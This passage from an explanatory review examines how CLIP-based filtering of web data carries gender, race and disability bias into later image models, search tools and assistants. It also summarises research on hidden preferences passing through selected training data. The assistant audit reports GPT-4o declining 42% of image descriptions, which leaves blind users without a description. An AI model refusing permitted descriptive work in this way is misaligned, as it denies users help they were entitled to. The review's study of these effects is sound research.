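The "unfiltered" set is almost certainly MetaCLIP's. Hugging Face's *MetaCLIP model, huge-sized version, patch resolution 14* describes a model trained on 2.5 billion pairs from Common Crawl. Sarridis and colleagues took their models from the OpenCLIP collection, and a copy of OpenCLIP's model list on Hugging Face gives a MetaCLIP address for the 2.5-billion-pair version. MetaCLIP's builders use no filter model, but they select and balance their pairs, so both datasets in the comparison are curated.

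The other problem is that DFNDR-2B contains more than filtered pairs. According to *MobileCLIP2* (2025), it has 1.9 billion samples, as many as DFN-2B, but adds machine-written captions and the outputs of two CLIP models. *MobileCLIP* (2023) explains this technique, which its developers call dataset reinforcement. They run a captioning model and several strong CLIP models over the training images once and store the results with the dataset. A new model then learns from the extra captions and from the stronger models' scores for how well images and texts match, which is a form of distillation.

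The scores for related training sets suggest that this extra material matters more than the filtering:

| Training set | Worst-group accuracy, cars | Worst-group accuracy, hair |
|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | 78.7% ± 5.0 | 78.0% ± 2.4 |
| DFN-2B | 62.8% ± 10.8 | 73.3% ± 7.8 |
| DataComp-1B | 62.0% ± 9.2 | 81.1% ± 6.0 |
| CommonPool, 12.8 billion pairs | 60.8% ± 7.2 | 82.1% ± 2.2 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B (probably MetaCLIP's) | 54.1% ± 18.7 | 77.7% ± 6.3 |

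DFN-2B, which is filtered but not reinforced, accounts for only about 9 of the 25 points. Some of the other 16 may come from architecture, since the models trained on DFNDR-2B include a family designed for mobile phones. On the hair test, the only one of the two that involves people, the supposedly unfiltered set did as well as DFNDR-2B and better than DFN-2B. DataComp-1B and CommonPool are nearly level on both tests, although some of the CommonPool models were trained on filtered data.

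Averages like these also mix models of different sizes. Matching the architectures gives a more interesting picture of the car test:

| Architecture, from small to large | LAION-2B | CommonCrawl-2.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 48.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 78.4% | 55.6% |

The two small models did slightly better with the set that is probably MetaCLIP's, while the three large ones did 22 to 25 points better with LAION-2B. Selecting pairs by match score may help make large models less sensitive to misleading backgrounds. But the sets come from different scrapes, and the training may have differed in other ways. The scores also vary widely within each column, so one model per cell is weak evidence.

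### How a model can do well on one test and badly on another

The results of Ghate and colleagues and Sarridis and colleagues are compatible. To decide whether someone is blonde, a model compares their picture with phrases about blonde and dark hair. It may identify everyone's hair color correctly and still place pictures of men closer to "criminal" than pictures of women, because the hair test doesn't use that word.

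Models trained on DFN-5B, the larger version of the DFN data, averaged 77.0% on the cars and 86.2% on the hair, among the best results in the survey, but the DFN family also had the highest association scores. Models may learn every regular pattern more reliably from cleaner pairs. A model would then learn what a pickup truck looks like on any background, and also which groups of people tend to appear with which words. If so, filtering could reduce mistakes caused by backgrounds but also strengthen stereotypes that are common in the captions.

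### From captions to associations

Testing that explanation requires knowing who appears with which words in the training data. Girrbach and colleagues made this possible for LAION-400M. They used software to find the people in each picture, had three image-language models label samples by apparent gender and race, and trained classifiers on the labels the models agreed on. About 42% of the people the classifiers labelled appeared to be men and 35% women. The rest were unclear or shared a detection box with someone of another gender.

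The researchers searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Compared with their share of the whole dataset, men were 57% more common in the matching pictures, people labelled Black were 51% more common, and people labelled Middle Eastern were 206% more common. Those labelled White or East Asian were 22% less common. The people in these pictures aren't necessarily offenders, since news photographs also show victims, lawyers and police officers. But a model trained to match pictures with captions could still learn to associate the overrepresented groups with crime.

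Next, they tested how well the gender balance of pictures captioned with a word predicts a model's associations with that word. They used more than 2,000 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", each found in at least 100 captions. For each word, they calculated the share of women among pictures showing only women or only men. They then used a version of the association test to measure how much closer the word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M.

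The two measures correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the pictures used to represent women and men. A straight line explains 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's associations, which the researchers summarise as 60–70% of its gender bias. Early versions of Stable Diffusion gave similar figures. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who weren't White.

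This correlation is strong evidence that models learn gender associations from their training data. The 60–70% figure describes differences between words, so it doesn't mean that balancing the pictures for every word would remove that much of the bias. The labels could also inflate the correlation somewhat. If the classifier tends to label an indistinct person in overalls as a man, a CLIP model may well make the same mistake.

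The result also can't show whether the filter or the web is responsible, because every pair in LAION-400M had already passed the filter. For each word, the ratio of women to men in the filtered data depends on their ratio in the unfiltered pool and their pass rates. Suppose the pool has three pictures of female nurses for every picture of a male nurse, and the filter passes 36% of the women and 30% of the men. The filtered ratio is 3.6 to 1, the same as if the pool had 3.6 female nurses for every male one and the filter treated them equally. A model trained on the filtered data would learn the same association in both cases, and the correlation with the data would be just as high.

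Hong and colleagues found gendered differences in which words pass a CLIP filter, so pass rates probably differ by gender for some words. Labelling the people in CommonPool by gender before and after filtering would show how much the filter adds to each word's gender association.

### Comparing the filter model with its successors

LAION's builders scored their image-caption pairs with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, so comparing OpenAI's models with those trained on LAION also compares a filter model with models trained on the data it filtered. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared the two families on FairFace, a set of face portraits, and PATA, a set of pictures of people in everyday scenes. For each picture, a model chose from a list of labels, some about crime and others about warmth or competence.

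They measured bias as a relative gap. If a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men as criminals, the gap is 4 / 8, or 0.5. These are the average gaps for crime labels in models trained on 400 million pairs:

| Pictures | Model size | Gender gap, OpenAI | Gender gap, LAION | Race gap, OpenAI | Race gap, LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | ViT-B/32 | 1.19 | 0.45 | 1.81 | 1.64 |
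| FairFace | ViT-L/14 | 0.23 | 2.18 | 5.28 | 2.76 |
| PATA | ViT-B/32 | 1.09 | 1.86 | 3.59 | 0.69 |
| PATA | ViT-L/14 | 0.20 | 3.10 | 1.54 | 2.18 |

The LAION model had the larger gender gap in three of the four comparisons and the smaller race gap in a different set of three. The paper's abstract states the reverse, that LAION data improves gender fairness and increases racial skew. On either account, the successors don't simply reproduce the filter model's pattern of bias.

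Relative gaps can exaggerate differences when a label is rare. On FairFace, OpenAI's larger model gave a crime label to 13% of faces and LAION's to 3%. If those figures describe a single label and equal numbers of women and men, OpenAI's model applied it to about 14.3% of one gender and 11.7% of the other, and LAION's to about 4.6% and 1.4%. The gap would then be about 3 percentage points for both models, even though LAION's relative gap is more than nine times as large.

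The evidence on dataset size is mixed too. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B increased the gender and race gaps for crime labels in three of four comparisons each, but it reduced the gender gap for warmth labels in three of four. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that more LAION data increases bias, which fits the crime labels but not the whole table.

### Criminal labels and dataset size

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, examined the same change in size with 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. Everyone in the portraits has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt. The models had to choose between "human being", four labels for animals, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table gives the share of men that each model labelled "criminal", first after training on LAION-400M and then on LAION-2B:

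| Men in the portraits | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |

With more data, the label "criminal" became less common in the two smaller architectures and much more common in the largest. Most of the increase, which the paper emphasises, came from "criminal" replacing another insulting label, "suspicious person". For Black men, "criminal" rose by 65 points, "suspicious person" fell by about as much, and "human being" hardly changed. For Latino men, "criminal" rose by 69 points and "suspicious person" fell by 75.

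The high percentages also depend on the choice of labels. Web captions rarely describe a portrait as "a human being", so this label, the only neutral option, is probably a poor match for any face. Al Sahili and colleagues tested other labels and portraits, and found that a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B gave a crime label to only 3% of faces. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, wording or architectures could easily reverse their results.

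The order of racial groups is more consistent across the models than the effect of dataset size. All six models labelled Black men "criminal" most often, and five of the six gave the label to Latino men more often than to White or Asian men. The captions in LAION-400M show a partly similar order. Crime words were most overrepresented for people labelled Middle Eastern, a group that the portraits don't include. They were also overrepresented for people labelled Black (51%) and, to a lesser extent, Latino (19%), but not for those labelled White or East Asian.

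That similarity suggests that the models learned the order from their training data, but the filter's role is unknown. LAION-2B has a lower cut-off and far more pairs than LAION-400M, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. It also includes no model trained on the unfiltered pool, where the captions may already have had the same order.

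## How image generators and assistants portray people

The fifth claim is that a filter's effects reach value-relevant behaviour, meaning outputs in which the treatment of people is at stake. A stereotyped association inside a model affects nobody until a product acts on it. Three cases cover most of the evidence:

| Request | What is at stake |
|---|---|
| "A ferry captain", typed into an image generator | Whom the generator draws when the user hasn't specified anyone |
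| "Describe this photo", with a picture of a disabled passenger | What an assistant mentions about the passenger, and what it assumes |
| "Friendly person", typed into an image search | Whose picture comes first |

CLIP can affect these outputs in several ways. Developers can train on image-caption pairs that CLIP selected, as Stable Diffusion's developers did. They can build one of CLIP's encoders into the product, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2. They can also use CLIP to score how well a product's outputs match the prompt, and keep the highest-scoring ones. Only the first requires filtering the product's own training data, though a built-in encoder may have been trained on data that an earlier model filtered.

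### How a filter changed whom a generator drew

The clearest evidence comes from a filter that used image classifiers instead of match scores. Before training DALL-E 2, OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 post by OpenAI, explains that the company trained the classifiers and set them to catch nearly everything objectionable, even though this caused many false alarms. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures were within the rules.

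OpenAI then trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier generator, on all the images and another, with the same settings, on the filtered set. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version drew more men than women, while the second drew almost only men.

Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filter's classifiers may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers a later generator, still gives both explanations.

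The word counts imply a much smaller shift than the pictures show. Filtering multiplied the ratio of "man" to "woman" by 0.94/0.86, or 1.09, which would turn three men for every woman into about 3.3, a change nobody would notice in a page of pictures. Perhaps the filter removed pictures of female executives at a much higher rate than pictures of women in general, or the generator exaggerated the imbalance, or OpenAI picked a striking example. The post gives no counts for that example.

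Even so, this is inheritance in the strict sense, because the two versions differed only in their filtering. The match-score filter that Hong and colleagues audited shifted the odds of male to female faces by a factor of 1.15. That shift is no smaller, although faces and words aren't directly comparable. The experiments with match-score filters described earlier used models that classify and match pictures, so they can't show whether a generator would respond the same way.

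### The reweighting that corrected it

OpenAI kept the filter and changed how much each remaining picture counted in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers of both, and gave each remaining image the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier estimates a probability of 0.8 that an image came from the unfiltered set, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI illustrates this with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so dogs fall from a half to a third of the data. With a classifier that recognises only the species, each dog would get a weight of (1/2)/(1/3), or 1.5, and each cat (1/2)/(2/3), or 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original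 balance.

The classifier has to be fairly weak for this to work. One that had learned the filter's rule perfectly would give every remaining image the same weight and so correct nothing, because filtering increases each remaining image's share of the dataset by the same factor. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognize broad kinds of picture, but not the exact rule, from the embeddings of a small CLIP model.

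With the weights, the reduction for "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and the 6% reduction for "man" became a 1% increase. (The post swaps the two words when it gives the new figures, but its earlier figures show which is which.) Further training with the weights also brought the filtered GLIDE model's pictures much closer to the unfiltered model's. The unfiltered model already drew more male chief executives than female ones, so the correction removed the imbalance added by the filter but not the one learned from the web. Weights also cannot bring back a kind of picture that the filter has removed entirely.

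### Whose picture a search ranks first

An image search based on CLIP embeds the query, compares it with the embedding of every picture and lists the closest first, with little other processing. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely such results follow a model's associations. The study used BLIP-2 and two of OpenAI's CLIP models, with 6,000 portraits divided equally among Asian, Black and White women and men.

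One test measured how strongly a model associated pleasant and unpleasant words with each group. It then searched the portraits with sentences such as "This is the word happy" and counted each group's share of the top 500 results. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.78. Another test started from a portrait and retrieved the 500 closest words, which gave a correlation of 0.81. The paper's main figure is 0.83 over 114 analyses, but 42 of those were baselines, such as checking whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The other 72 averaged about 0.82.

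These high correlations are partly to be expected, because the associations and the search results are both computed from the same similarities between the same embeddings. Ghate and colleagues respond that the link isn't automatic, since the correlation fell to about 0.5 for Asian men and Black men in one test with BLIP-2. Portraits and names of Black women were the closest to unpleasant words, followed by those of Black men, while those of Asian women were the closest to pleasant words. The models also linked both pleasant and unpleasant emotional words most strongly to White people and least to Black women, so Black women would tend to appear lower in searches for those words.

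This is good evidence that associations affect search results, the last step of the fifth claim. The study didn't vary the training data, so it can't show that filtering caused the results. OpenAI's CLIP is the filter model here, not a later model trained on filtered data, and any search tool built on it inherits its associations directly.

### Wheelchairs as the default

Most recent tests of generators and assistants compare finished products. In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026), 17 generators each produced 20 pictures for each of 352 prompts, such as "Photo of a disabled Person at a museum". Each prompt used one of seven words for disability, or none. Software cropped each picture to its main person, sorted the cropped pictures into ten clusters by similarity and described them.

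Two clusters consisted mainly of elderly people in wheelchairs. Judging by their sizes, the two held about 73% of the pictures of a "disabled" person and about 81% of those of a "mobility impaired" person. According to the paper, 28.7% of American adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment, so fewer than half of disabled adults have trouble moving around, and not all of those use a wheelchair. Many pictures of blind people had blindfolds. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) cites earlier studies that also found too many wheelchairs, elderly people and sad faces.

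The age and gender of the people shown also changed when the prompt mentioned disability. Older white women appeared 11 times as often when the prompt contained "disabled" as when it mentioned no disability, and young white women appeared about a third as often. The first ratio may be so high partly because the generators otherwise produced few images of older women. In the wheelchair clusters, men tended to appear in parks and museums and women at home. The other clusters include many people with no stated disability. Among these, the cluster for cooking, cleaning and feeding a baby showed mostly women, while those for studying and sport showed mostly men.

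Web captions could easily lead image generators to depict disabled people in wheelchairs by default, even without any filter. A generator can only depict "a disabled person" by showing a visible sign of disability, and a wheelchair is easier to show than deafness or a learning disability. People who caption photographs also rely on visible signs. The users in Bennett and colleagues' interviews usually mentioned a disability only through things like canes and guide dogs.

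Filtering captions by match score might strengthen the association between disability and wheelchairs. Lichtenberg and colleagues scored generated pictures against captions that name a disability, using ViT-L/14, the CLIP model that DataComp used with a cut-off of 0.243. The wheelchair clusters averaged 0.24 and 0.22, and the others between 0.16 and 0.20. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the lower-scoring clusters contain more people with no stated disability, whose pictures should match such captions poorly. But if real photographs score similarly, a correct caption about a deaf man at the gym is more likely to fail the filter than one about an old man in a wheelchair. A developer who used the score to pick the best of several generated pictures would also favour wheelchairs. Both effects could occur without prejudiced captions, because visible details raise the score.

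### What assistants add to a description

*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) tested 15 assistants on 200 synthetic pictures of people at work and leisure. Each assistant described every picture once with a neutral prompt and nine more times with a prompt saying that the person might have a particular kind of disability. The pictures showed no sign of a disability.

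In the paper's example, the neutral prompt produced a description of someone working at a desk in a tidy office. When the prompt mentioned mental health, the same person became "seemingly withdrawn and tense", and the lighting hinted at emotional strain. A language model compared each pair of descriptions and marked this sort of unsupported guess. These are some of the results:

| Assistant | Descriptions with unsupported guesses | Descriptions partly or wholly declined |
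|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 94% | 0.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 41% | 2% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 39% | 0.2% |
| Phi-4-MM | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 42% |

Outright stereotypes were much rarer, at about 10% or less for every assistant. The prompts probably exaggerate the problem, because asking for a description "considering they may have" a disorder invites speculation. Such a prompt is also a poor substitute for a photograph in which a disability is visible. GPT-4o's low figure reflects refusals, which spare a blind user a wrong guess about a picture but also leave them without a description.

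The range from 3% to 94% is hard to attribute to web captions alone. These assistants differ in size, data and almost everything else, but all of them were trained further after learning from web data, and that later training probably largely determines when they decline or speculate.

### Preferences that the captions don't mention

The effects described so far come from visible content, such as fewer captions about women or more about wheelchairs. Experiments with language models suggest that data can also pass on preferences that readers can't see in it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the same model on them. The second copy then named owls as its favourite animal more often, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

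Researchers have disagreed about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student with all its weights in training named cats only 3% of the time after about 26,000 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest adapter. But with 500,000 different sequences, full training also passed on the preference strongly. The effect therefore doesn't depend on adapters. Feng and colleagues conclude that more varied data strengthens it, which matters for web datasets because they are larger still.

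A student model is much more likely to pick up its teacher's preferences when both started as the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with small language models called Pythia. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 percentage points.

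Hidden preferences can also pass from text training into generated images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained an image-language model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats, then used it as the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of cats rose by 8.9 percentage points. Preferences for colours and art styles barely appeared in the images. Students of a teacher that expressed hatred of cats also made the generator draw more of them, so the training mainly passed on the topic rather than the attitude towards it. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a student can acquire hidden preferences from a teacher's counts of shapes in images, and its tests include preferences for faces as well as animals.

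### Whether choosing real examples is enough

In those experiments the teacher wrote the data, whereas a filter only chooses among texts that others wrote. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* explains why choosing can be enough. Let $p$ be a question, $r$ an answer, and $s$ an instruction such as "always respond in Spanish". The effect of the instruction on the answer's probability is roughly a product of two vectors:

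$$\log P(r\mid p,s)-\log P(r\mid p)\approx v_s\cdot\psi(p,r)$$

Here $v_s$ is the direction in which the instruction pushes the model, and $\psi(p,r)$ represents the example. Most examples have nothing to do with Spanish, but for nearly all of them the product of $\psi(p,r)$ and $v_s$ is slightly positive or negative. Training on many examples with small positive products moves the model in that direction. In one experiment, a model trained on selected English answers began to reply in Spanish.

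That selection used the product itself as its score, taken as the difference between a better and a worse answer. Suppose the correlation between a pair's match score and its pull towards some trait is only 0.01. If both follow bell curves, keeping the top 30% of pairs by match score raises the average pull by about 0.012 standard deviations. Selecting by the pull itself would raise it by 1.16, a hundred times as much. According to the paper's slides, the method works less well on data with a single answer per question, because such examples vary less. Captions are closer to that kind of data.

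*Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to web filtering. The researchers took 8,000 photographs with human captions and made eight versions of each, with tiny changes to cropping, colour and compression. Models trained to prefer owls then selected the version of each photograph for which they gave the caption the highest probability. Neither the prompt nor the score referred to owls, and the captions stayed the same. The researchers trained new student models on the selected versions and compared them with students trained on versions selected by neutral models, using questions that offered a choice of eight animals.

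In Qwen3-VL, owl answers rose from 28.6% to 39.1%. In the other three models, they rose by about 1 point, though owls also became more probable relative to the other animals. A preference for Ronald Reagan among eight American presidents also transferred, and his share of answers in Qwen3-VL rose from 4.2% to 7.8%. Some students passed their preference for owls to a second generation through captions that contained no owl words. This is a reason for caution about replacing alt text with machine-written captions.

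This study extends the idea from language models to models that handle images, but its setup differs greatly from LAION's. Kim and colleagues deliberately trained the choosers to have one strong preference. Choosers with a much weaker preference produced only small shifts that didn't meet the study's criterion for transfer. The chooser and student also started from the same model, and none of the four tests in which they started from different models met the criterion. Owl answers didn't consistently increase when the questions listed no animals.

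A web filter could pass on an unrelated preference only if CLIP's own biases affected its scores on captions about other things, and if that effect reached a successor that usually starts from random weights. The effect would also have to persist despite the opposing influence of billions of other captions. No experiment has yet shown all of this. These conditions are easier to meet when a developer uses a model to choose further training data for a copy of itself. For LAION and DataComp, the visible content of the missing captions is a much better supported explanation.

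### How later training changes the picture

Developers usually modify a model after it has learned from web data and before they release it. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a system-level change for prompts such as "firefighter" that specify neither race nor gender. In an internal test, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. According to the post, the system applies this technique when it receives such a prompt, so the underlying generator may well still portray people as it did before.

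Panda and colleagues report that more careful prompts and fine-tuning on preferred descriptions both substantially reduced unsupported guesses about disability. Further training can also unintentionally change a model so that its associations no longer predict its outputs. Ghate and colleagues cite a study of language models in which reducing bias before fine-tuning did little to prevent discriminatory results afterwards, and one of image-language models in which the biases before and after fine-tuning didn't consistently correspond.

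Later training can change how a model portrays people, so a balanced set of firefighters from a current image generator is weak evidence that its training data was balanced. Likewise, a patronising description from an assistant is weak evidence that a caption filter is at fault. To test whether a model inherited a bias from filtering, researchers need the model from before its later training, or two versions that had the same later training but whose data was filtered differently. Image search is the simplest place to look, because a product that ranks pictures by unmodified CLIP embeddings has had no later training that could hide what the encoders learned.

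## Ways to pass on less of the filter's bias

Developers can mix filtered pairs back into the whole pool, finish multilingual training on English data, or reweight the pairs that a filter leaves. They can also change how they choose pairs, or change the text before or after choosing. These remedies reduce some of the match score's biases, but most introduce biases from other sources.

### Choosing pairs from a list of concepts

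OpenAI couldn't have used CLIP to choose CLIP's own training data. It looked for texts containing any of 500,000 terms and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, reconstructed this method from OpenAI's brief description and called the result MetaCLIP. Their list has four sources:

| Source | Entries |
|---|---|
| Words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia | 251,465 |
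| Two-word phrases from Wikipedia whose words tend to go together | 100,646 |
| Sets of synonyms in WordNet, a database of English words | 86,654 |
| Titles of frequently viewed Wikipedia articles | 61,235 |

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Drop every text that contains no entry from the list. This removes about half of the English texts, including many file names and product codes.
2. Count how many of the remaining texts contain each entry.
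3. Give each entry a probability. It is 1 if the entry's count is below a cap, and the cap divided by the count otherwise.
4. For each pair, make a random draw for every entry in its text, and keep the pair if any draw succeeds.

With a cap of $t$, and $n_e$ texts containing entry $e$, the chance of keeping a pair is

$$1-\prod_{e}\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n_e}\right)\right)$$

Suppose the cap is 20,000, and "ferry" occurs in 200,000 texts, "harbour" in 100,000 and "dusk" in 400,000. Their selection probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, so "Red ferry leaving the harbour at dusk" has a chance of about 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 32%, of being kept. The other words are too common to matter. The word "photo" occurred in 54 million of the 1.6 billion texts in the researchers' first pool, so a text that matched only that entry would have a 0.04% chance of being kept.

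Balancing the data matters more than its quantity. A small CLIP model trained on all 1.6 billion matched pairs reached 61.9% on ImageNet, compared with 65.5% for one trained on the 400 million balanced pairs. A larger model trained on 400 million pairs reached 76.2%, ahead of OpenAI's model (75.5%) and one trained on LAION-400M (72.7%).

The researchers also applied the method to CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs, which allows a rough comparison with match-score filtering. A model trained on MetaCLIP's selection scored 76.7% on ImageNet, about the same as the 76.4% from keeping the top 30% by match score. A model trained on DataComp-1B, which also favours images like ImageNet's, scored 79.2%. The training settings differed somewhat, but a developer evidently doesn't need a filter model to get most of the benefit of filtering.

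MetaCLIP did better on the researchers' own pool, where a billion pairs gave 79.0%. They suspect that part of the difference comes from the software behind CommonPool, which collected only image addresses that start with "http". Many websites use shorter addresses, such as the ferry company's "/photos/ferry-2041.jpg", so CommonPool would have missed the ferry photograph before any filter could score it.

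The method never uses the image, which is its obvious weakness. The caption "Cheap island ferry tickets" has the same chance of selection under a photograph of the ferry as under one of the ticket office. Balancing still seems to improve the match between text and image indirectly. Annotators gave 100 balanced pairs an average rating of 4.41 out of 5 for how well the text matched the image, compared with 3.72 for 100 unbalanced pairs.

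### Who chose the list

The people who edit and read Wikipedia, and those who compiled WordNet, effectively chose MetaCLIP's concepts. Xu and colleagues also tried using the 500,000 most frequent terms in the web captions, but that list was worse and included misspellings and badly written text.

Balancing helps groups that captions identify with a rare word. "Queer" occurred in about 19,000 texts, just below the cap, so the algorithm kept all of them. In the match-score audit, by contrast, "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" were among the words with the lowest pass rates. But balancing can't help people whose captions don't mention their group. If the caption for a photograph of an older woman gives only her job title, the photograph's chance of being kept depends on how common that job title is.

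A missing entry doesn't always exclude an image-caption pair, because another word in the caption can match a different entry. Only one of the 200 class names in a test of bird species matched the list, yet the larger MetaCLIP model scored 75.9% on that test, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's.

The choice of list can still have a large effect. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) takes its concepts from a knowledge graph, a database of things and how they are related. A model trained on the resulting 33 million images scored 38.3% on a test of 1,010 species, compared with 16.7% for a model of the same size trained on DataComp-1B's 1.4 billion. It scored lower than the DataComp-1B model on ImageNet's 590 classes that aren't living things, with 57.9% compared with 69.1%. A developer who cared about canes and Braille displays could presumably add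 many names for them to the list, if enough captions use those names.

Removing the filter model doesn't remove the bias that models learn from the web data itself. In the survey of embedding tests, MetaCLIP models had about the same association scores as LAION models. In the survey by Sarridis and colleagues, models trained on MetaCLIP's newer worldwide data averaged 49.7% worst-group accuracy on the car test, while those trained on DFN-5B, which a filter model selected, averaged 77.0%. However, the four largest worldwide models alone ranged from 31.2% to 76.8% on the car test, and on the hair test the worldwide models scored 84.2%, close to the DFN-5B models' 86.2%.

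### A list for every language

The original MetaCLIP discarded all non-English text. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed that rule and built lists from Wikipedia in 329 languages and WordNet in 31. Software identifies each caption's language and compares the caption only with that language's list, because a word like "mit" means different things in German and English.

A cap of 20,000 would be far too high for a language with few captions, because almost none of its entries would reach it. The researchers therefore gave each language its own cap, set so that entries that don't exceed it supply the same share of matches as in English, about 6%. If a language had five entries that occurred 1, 2, 3, 14 and 80 times, the three rarest would supply 6 of its 100 matches, so the cap would be 3. The algorithm would keep every text that contains one of those three, while the two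 common entries would give a text a 21% and a 4% chance of being kept.

In a test with small models, replacing one cap for all languages with a separate cap for each language raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7%. Accuracy on a version of ImageNet with class names in 280 languages stayed at 31.5%. The change therefore mainly helped English, probably because the single cap had let in so many common words from other languages that they crowded out English pairs.

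The main experiment used a much larger model and varied the languages and the number of training examples:

| Training data | Examples | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street, naming items | GeoDE, naming objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% | 37.2% | 93.4% |
| Other languages | 17 billion | 71.4% | 68.6% | 35.7% | 91.7% |
| All languages | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% | 37.2% | 94.3% |
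| All languages | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% | 37.9% | 93.4% |

For the same amount of training, adding the other languages raised scores on landmarks by 13 points and lowered them on ImageNet by about one. It made little difference to scores on everyday objects. With 2.3 times as much training, the worldwide model also beat the English one on ImageNet.

Chuang and colleagues conclude that English and non-English data help each other in a large enough model. They chose 29 billion examples so that the worldwide model would train on as many English pairs as the English model, which is a reasonable comparison for a developer deciding whether to add languages. But they didn't train an English model on 29 billion examples, so some of the improvement on ImageNet may come from the extra training. Even after 29 billion examples, the next smaller model scored 78.8% on ImageNet with worldwide data,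 compared with 79.5% with English data.

The paper calls its approach a "no-filter philosophy", but the researchers skipped only the filters for match score and language. They still used a safety classifier to remove sexual and violent content. A filter of this kind made OpenAI's image generator draw fewer female chief executives.

### Translating before filtering

A developer who wants to keep a match-score filter can translate the captions into the language the filter handles best. An English filter can match a photograph of a ferry to the caption "ferry" much more easily than to the Finnish original, "lautta".

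Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, translated all the captions in DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs into English. They filtered the pairs with a public DFN and trained identical small models on the results. For each method, they report the cut-off that gave the best average:

| Captions | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average over 38 tasks |
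|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| Filtered in the original language, then translated | 30.4% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| Translated, then filtered | 32.9% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
| Best originals and best translations together | 33.6% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

Translating captions after filtering made the model worse. The filter had already dropped the images whose captions were in languages it couldn't process, so translation only added errors to the remaining captions. Translating before filtering changes the ranking of the entire pool, so every pair needs a new score. The top fifth of the pool before translation shared only about two-thirds of its images with the top fifth after translation.

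The paper's counts also give an estimate of how much language affects the pass rate. About 40 million of the 128 million captions were in English. These are the numbers of pairs in the top 20%:

| Original language | Kept before translation | Pass rate | Kept after translation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.9 million | 37% | 11.0 million | 28% |
| Other | 10.7 million | 12% | 14.6 million | 17% |

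The ratio of the pass rates fell from 3.1 to 1.7. Much of the original gap therefore came from the filter's difficulty with other languages rather than from worse alt text. The remaining gap could come from worse alt text, translation errors or unfamiliar subjects.

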